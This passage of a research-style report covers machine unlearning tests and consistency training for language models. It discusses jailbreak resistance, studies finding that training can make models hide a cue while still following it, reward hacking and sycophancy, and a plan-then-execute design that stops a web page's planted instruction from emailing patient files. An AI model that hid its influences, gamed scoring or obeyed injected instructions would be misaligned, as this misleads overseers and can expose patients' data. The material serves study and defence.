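Verifiers can also give conflicting results. Xue and colleagues describe earlier work in which the same model passed one criterion and failed another, and they warn that a company could report only the favourable result. The clinic should therefore agree on the test with the developer before the deletion.

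### Relearning tests

If a method has only hidden the woman's history, a little more training may bring it back. In a *relearning test*, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on part of the deleted material, or on something related, and checks what else returns. This test would show that the model with the penalty on its logits had only hidden the history, since Yang and Yeung say that model relearns at once.

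Suppose the deleted record contains ten facts. The tester trains the unlearned model on four of them and asks about the other six, and the model gets five right. The four facts might be enough to infer the rest, so the tester has to run the same test on a model retrained without the record. If the retrained model gets only one right, the unlearned model's better result is evidence that the record still influences its weights. If the retrained model also gets five right, the test provides no such evidence.

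Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, also recommend comparing recovery with that of a retrained model. If retraining is too expensive, they suggest explicitly naming a substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set or a smaller retrained model. If a record entered at a late stage of training, the developer can repeat only that stage without it.

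The extra training itself can cause drift. When Yang and Yeung retaught the facts to models that had never forgotten them, those models drifted past the limit of 0.5 in 31 of 45 cases, and longer training generally caused more drift. Every model in the comparison should therefore get the same amount of training, and the tester should subtract the drift found in a model that never forgot the facts.

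Slow relearning is a bad sign, as fast relearning is. A model that learns the facts more slowly than the retrained one isn't equivalent to it, perhaps because the unlearning damaged it. Yu and colleagues' gradient ascent runs show that methods can easily overshoot.

How much relearning matters in practice depends on who can train the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train it. Patients who can only type messages can't, but they can try to recover the information with paraphrases, other languages and jailbreaks. Yoon, Jun and No cite work in which rounding the weights to save memory brought back hidden information, without any attack.

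### What should count as unlearning?

Yoon, Jun and No want researchers to use "machine unlearning" only for retrain equivalence, which means reproducing, exactly or approximately, the model that would have existed without a precisely specified forget set. Papers on language models also apply the term to making certain answers less likely, scrambling the activations for certain topics, replacing one fact with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. These may all be worth doing, but none of them aims at retrain equivalence.

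They argue that the loose usage has distorted the tests. TOFU compared unlearned models with a retrained one, but some later papers dropped that comparison and counted wrong answers instead. A model that refuses every question then gets a perfect score, even if the retrained model would have answered some of them from other sources. Another benchmark, WMDP, measures whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, but that knowledge doesn't correspond to any particular set of training records.

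In their best example, a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to make the model unlearn the solutions, it could teach the model to refuse those problems. The model would then pass a test in which it is asked for the solutions, but it would still have the skill it gained from them. Under retrain equivalence, it has to lose whatever part of that skill a model retrained without the solutions would lack, however useful.

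The case for a weaker goal, *non-disclosure*, is that harm often comes from what a model reveals, not from what its weights contain. A developer can test for disclosure without a retrained model, and can often prevent it with little computation. Retrain equivalence may even protect people less. If a local newspaper also wrote about the woman's rash, a model retrained without her medical record could still tell strangers about it. It could also invent a history for her because it no longer has the true one. Yoon, Jun and No accept both points, but reply that a promise to remove the influence of some data doesn't include a promise that the model will be accurate or withhold information.

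Imitating a retrained model can also expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues) describes an attack that reconstructs data nobody asked to delete, in tasks that are safe when nothing is deleted. To see how, suppose a clinic publishes the median age of its patients and recalculates it exactly after each deletion. An attacker who has registered several fake patients aged 1 can withdraw them one at a time. Each withdrawal moves the median up through the ages of real patients and so reveals those ages to the attacker.

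The woman probably wants a chatbot that doesn't depend on her record and doesn't talk about her. Her agreement with the developer could state these as separate requirements, since a model retrained without her record is the right standard for the first but useless for the second. Yoon, Jun and No would also accept qualified names such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that anyone who claims data unlearning compares the result with a retrained model or a stated substitute.

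## Can a system be made to ignore the right things and nothing else?

A developer whose chatbot fails these tests can train the model to ignore the excluded information, or keep that information from reaching the model. Training works on free text, but it also tends to reduce the model's use of information that should count. Withholding the excluded information can guarantee that it has no effect, without testing the model, but only where a program can separate it from everything else.

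### Training a model to answer as if the cue were absent

*Consistency training*, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without the excluded information, usually needs pairs of prompts. For the clinic, x could be the patient's message and x₀ the same message without "I think it's shingles". The model's own response to x₀ is the training target, so nobody has to write down the right diagnosis. The four methods below differ in what they compare.

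*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the text of the answers. The original model answers x₀, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer, y, to x. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y after reading x. Let p be the original model's probabilities for each answer k without the guess, and q the trained model's probabilities with it. Averaged over many sampled targets, the loss is

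−Σ p(k) log q(k) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of p, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only if q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the patient's guess has no effect, whether or not it is right.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Its loss is the average of

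‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

over layers and tokens, where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. Irpan and colleagues first tried the idea with activation patching. When they copied the activations from x₀ into Gemma 2 2B at every layer of the prompt, the share of questions on which it avoided a user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. The other 14% may not reflect much influence. The model gets 39% of these questions wrong without any suggestion, and if its errors fell evenly on three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance. ACT trains the weights to produce such activations without patching. Comparing all tokens made training unstable, so the loss covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

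*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced *attention consistency training* (AttCT). For each token, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one. AttCT's loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these shares with and without the cue, averaged over layers, heads and tokens.

*Rate matching consistency training* (RMCT), from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compares how often the model follows the cue. The developer samples many replies to both prompts and gives each reply to x the reward

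r = −(p₁ − p₀)(T − p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the suggested answer with and without the cue, and T is 1 if this reply gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a reply that gives the suggested answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply earns +0.14. Training makes the rewarded replies more common until the rates match and every reward is zero.

Ignoring the cue gives the best possible value in all four methods, whether or not the cue is right. A model that answers every question with the same letter would also match RMCT's two rates exactly.

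Imran and colleagues designed RMCT because BCT penalises every departure from the target text, including a remark such as "You mention shingles, but the streaks suggest a plant", so a model can learn to drop the remark while still following the guess. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on one kind of cue and tested them on six. Among answers that a cue had changed, BCT made both models mention the cue much less often. RMCT mostly avoided this, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained kind of cue less. RMCT also made both models follow the other five kinds less often on average, while BCT did so only in Llama. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, with 256 sampled replies for each, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 questions.

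Training the clinic's chatbot not to mention the patient's theory would restrict the chatbot more than the clinic asked, and would make any influence the theory still had harder to notice.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on sycophancy and jailbreaks. In the sycophancy tests, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the jailbreak tests, text such as a role-play scenario surrounded a harmful request, and the model was supposed to respond as if the request stood alone. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

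| | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answered correctly when the user suggested nothing | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training reduced sycophancy more in models that were more sycophantic to begin with. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, with no loss of accuracy.

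BCT almost eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The training examples contained only harmful requests, so training didn't reward the model for telling the two apart. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the increase in refusals to the rule they used to choose training settings, and expect that adding harmless examples would help. They warn that models trained this way may learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy tests can't rule this out, because the user's suggestion was always wrong.

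### Correct cues lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, placing a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" before each one. They recorded their predictions before running the relevant experiments, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched those predictions.

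All four methods reduced the effect of wrong cues, as intended. Before training, a wrong cue changed 55.5% of the answers that Llama would otherwise have got right. This fell to 35.0% with BCT, 27.4% with AttCT, 23.6% with ACT and 4.2% with RMCT. The training transferred less well to five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading worked examples. On Gemma, RMCT transferred best, although Gupta and colleagues had predicted that BCT would. On Llama, BCT left the average for the other cues unchanged at 42.1%.

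The selectivity test used questions that a model had answered wrongly without a cue, each now paired with a cue that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the named answer before and after training. The last two columns come from a separate test of how much of the harm from wrong cues the training removed.

| Model and method | Followed a correct cue | Followed a wrong cue | Harm removed, cue before the question | Harm removed, cue at the end |
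|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 93% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97% | 62% |

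Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and slightly more in six of the eight rows. Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the cues were. They named the correct answer on only 239 of the 1,213 training questions (about 20%), slightly less often than random guessing among four options would. By Bayes' rule, ignoring them was the correct thing to learn from this data.

However, this training would have had much the same effect with better cues, because its objective never rewards following a good one. BCT trains a model to repeat the answer it gave without the cue. For Gemma, that answer differed from the cue's on 144 of the 239 questions where the cue was correct. For Llama, the figure was 114. On those questions, BCT trained the model to reject a valid correction. This matches what tests of sycophancy and useful updating found when developers tried other ways of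 making models less deferential.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. In one version, they shifted each target towards the suggested answer as if the user were right 80% of the time. In another, they used the answer key: they kept correct targets, replaced a wrong target if the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but also of wrong ones. To call a method selective, they had required that correct cues lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. On Gemma, all three methods missed this limit, with ratios of 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 with the shifted targets and 1.06 with the answer key. A different kind of objective may do better. They cite an experiment that rewarded a model only for correct answers, using cues that were right half the time. That model still performed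 well when the cue was right.

The position of the cue mattered almost as much as the method. In training, the cue always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harm, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before training. The clinic's patient gives his guess after describing his symptoms, so training only on messages that open with a guess might achieve little. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the effect for cues at the start.

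RMCT's figures for Gemma overstate how well the model resists cues. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the test questions that had no cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, the measured reduction in harm at the end of the prompt fell from 38% to 10%. At higher learning rates, Gemma answered nearly every question with the same letter.

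In both models, a few attention heads, seven in Gemma and three in Llama, carry a cue's effect to the answer. After training, restoring these heads to the values they have without the cue corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while restoring random heads corrected at most 12%. Before training, the same intervention corrected 82% of such errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Consistency training therefore made cues less effective without removing the pathway through these heads. With ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which pass less of the cue on to these heads after training.

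These small models gave a single letter without reasoning, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before they answer. Larger models may learn to be more selective, but a developer would need to test them with correct cues in several positions to find out.

### When the answer without the cue is already bad

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on x₀ to x, so the behaviour on x₀ must be good. Irpan and colleagues ensured this in their jailbreak data by keeping only requests that the model refused when they were presented alone. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied models that already had a fault. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied BCT, ACT and five other methods for making a model self-consistent. The table shows the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage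 points.

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on an accidental correlation in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment each fell in at least 19 of 20 runs with either ACT or BCT. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs with ACT and 13 of 20 with BCT, though the BCT result could be chance.

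Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which appear in only some versions of a prompt, and strengthens coherent ones, which appear in all of them. A sycophantic model praises and agrees in much the same way every time, while reward hacking takes many forms. They compared a small and a large Llama model's replies to the same prompts and found that the replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, because comparing two models doesn't show whether one model's fault persists when a prompt is reworded.

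They also suspect that merely training a model on its own replies produces much of the improvement. When they did this without any method for enforcing agreement, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. The 7.1-point drop is similar to what some of the other five methods achieved, but far too small to account for the results of BCT and ACT.

For sycophancy, their simpler explanation is that the faulty models' replies to x₀ were often already sycophantic, so the training target contained the fault. This explanation is probably incomplete, because in their own example x₀ just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with.

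The danger seems smaller for instruction-tuned chatbots. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the tuned versions. Side effects can still depend on the method. Gautam and colleagues tried to stop Gemma 3 27B from sounding distressed when users repeatedly rejected its answers. BCT nearly eliminated the distressed tone, while ACT and AttCT made it worse.

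### Matching quality instead of words

Demir and colleagues compared the quality of the replies rather than their wording, because they allow harmless differences such as pronouns. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same response, 379 as needing different responses (for example, a request for notable female or male film-makers) and 466 as allowing either.

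They first trained a small Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model* scores sampled replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. The replies became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. On DiscrimEval, the set of decision scenarios described earlier, this model had a larger gap between groups than any model trained with one of their remedies.

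The reward model was part of the cause. In 69% of comparisons, it scored an identical reply higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and in 74% it scored the reply higher when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman. Both advantages averaged about 0.24 points on its scale. A constant advantage has no effect on training, because the method only compares replies to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored a reply higher when it was paired with the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, and this difference rewards the model being trained for tailoring its replies to the group.

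Their most successful remedy adds a penalty based on average scores. For the prompt about a woman, let μ be the average score of the model's own replies. Then take its replies to the matching prompt about a man, change "he" to "she" and so on, score them with the woman's prompt, and call their average μ′. The penalty is

½(μ − μ′)²,

with a matching term for the man's prompt. If the averages are 6 and 7, the penalty is 0.5. Scoring both sets of replies with the same prompt cancels the reward model's preference for one prompt over the other, and the wording is free to vary.

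Equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, since "see a specialist" and "wait a week" might get the same score. But matching average scores did best when three other models graded the replies for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability. Matching the probability of each next word did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on open questions, where the replies began alike and then diverged. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, the model trained that way added responsibility for gender inclusion, which it left out for a male executive.

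None of the remedies stopped the differences from growing. Even with the best one, the reward model scored replies written for a prompt's own group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the converted replies.

Demir and colleagues tested separately whether the model still used race and gender where they matter. They trained it on a mixture of pairs and applied the penalty only to those labelled as needing the same response. On pairs that call for different responses, the graders' scores stayed close to those of the starting model, while ordinary training lowered them, though the three graders agreed only modestly beyond chance. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the model trained with the penalty correctly answered fewer of the questions that require different treatment than the ordinarily trained model did, and its gap on DiscrimEval was just as large. The evidence for selectivity is therefore mixed,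 but unlike the four consistency methods, this training used labels that mark where the information should count.

### Keeping the information out

The nurse's impression has its own field in the patient's file, so the clinic's software can leave it out of the prompt. If g is the program that builds the prompt and f is the chatbot, the reply is

Y = f(g(R, Z), U).

If g(R, Z) is the same for every value of Z, then for any given seed the reply is also the same for every Z, which satisfies the same-seed condition. This is noninterference by construction, and it still holds if the developer replaces the model. The clinic only needs to check g, which may be a few lines of code, rather than the model's billions of weights.

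The guarantee fails if the chatbot can reach the note by another route, such as a stored memory or a tool that opens the whole file. It also doesn't cover any effects the nurse's suspicion had before the software built the prompt. She may have ordered a skin scraping to look for mites, and the order appears elsewhere in the file. She may have told the patient, who now asks whether it could be scabies. The clinic has to decide whether the order and the patient's question count as relevant content or as proxies that the program should remove too.

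*Redaction* is harder because it has to find the excluded information inside ordinary text. A program that deletes guesses such as "I think it's shingles" must recognise every way of phrasing them, and any it misses still reach the chatbot. Cutting more aggressively catches more guesses but also removes evidence, such as the remark that the rash feels just like last time. The gap left by a cut can also reveal what was removed, as in "my [removed] is pregnant and I'm worried about infecting her".

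If the redactor is a language model, it reads the guess while deciding what to cut. It might delete a mention of burning pain from a message that suggests shingles but keep it in one that doesn't, and the guess would then have influenced the relevant content. Imran and colleagues add that some information, such as a user's attitudes, can be spread over a whole text rather than contained in particular words. They turned to training partly because such information is so difficult to remove from the text or from a model's activations.

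A form with fixed fields avoids the search. The patient enters where the rash is, when it started, what it feels like and what he did the day before, and the chatbot receives only those answers. This keeps out his written guess, but his belief can still affect his answers, because someone who suspects shingles may be more likely to tick "burning" than "itching". The form also leaves out anything it has no box for, perhaps including the weeding.

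Some clinics will need a model that reads the whole file, for instance to warn staff about infection. They can ask a second model for a blind diagnosis based on the symptoms alone. The note has no influence on the diagnosis if the clinic always uses the blind one, but it can influence the choice if a person who has read it chooses between the two diagnoses whenever they differ. The clinic can also treat disagreement only as an alarm, which amounts to running a perturbation test on every patient, and it then has to allow for the noise floor.

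A blind reviewer also needs a description of the case that the nurse's note hasn't influenced. If the first model writes the case summary, the note may lead it to describe the streaks as "burrow-like lines", which suggests scabies without using the word. The reviewer should get the patient's own message, or a summary by a model that hasn't read the note.

Similar designs protect a system against text written by strangers. Suppose the clinic's assistant can read web pages and send email, and one page contains an instruction to send patients' files to an outside address. A developer can have one model use the patient's request to plan all the steps before anything opens the page. A second model, which has no access to email, reads the page and returns only a value of a fixed type, such as a date. An ordinary program carries out the plan and never lets that value change which steps it takes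 or where it sends anything. The page then cannot influence those decisions, though false information on the page can still produce a wrong date.

A fixed plan makes the assistant less flexible. For example, it can't act on a page's notice that bookings have moved to another site, because the plan has no such step. The developer can let a few values affect the plan and limit how much information each can carry. A choice among three options conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. But the information adds up, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages. An attacker who controls even one answer can cause harm if that answer determines whether a payment goes ahead.

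To keep private data out of a particular decision, a program can label each private item, copy the label to everything computed from it, and block labelled results from reaching that decision. This method is very coarse when applied to language models, because any word of a reply may depend on any word of the prompt, so a single private sentence in the prompt causes the entire reply to be labelled. The system that deleted every reply whose prompt had contained a deleted message faced the same problem. Developers can reduce the problem by splitting the work into many small prompts, but the answers then draw on less context.

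Information withheld at one stage of training can still enter at the next. Demir and colleagues tuned their starting model on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person. The tuned model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Reinforcement learning made it helpful, but although nobody had asked for differences in how it treated groups, the reward model's preferences helped bring them back.

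Withholding the patient's guess also blocks uses that the clinic wants to allow, since a chatbot that never sees the guess can't reassure him about it. To get around this, the clinic can have one model choose the diagnosis and level of urgency without seeing the guess, then have a second model read the full message and write the reply. A program copies the diagnosis and level of urgency word for word into a box at the top of the reply. The guess can still change the text below the box, but not what is in it.
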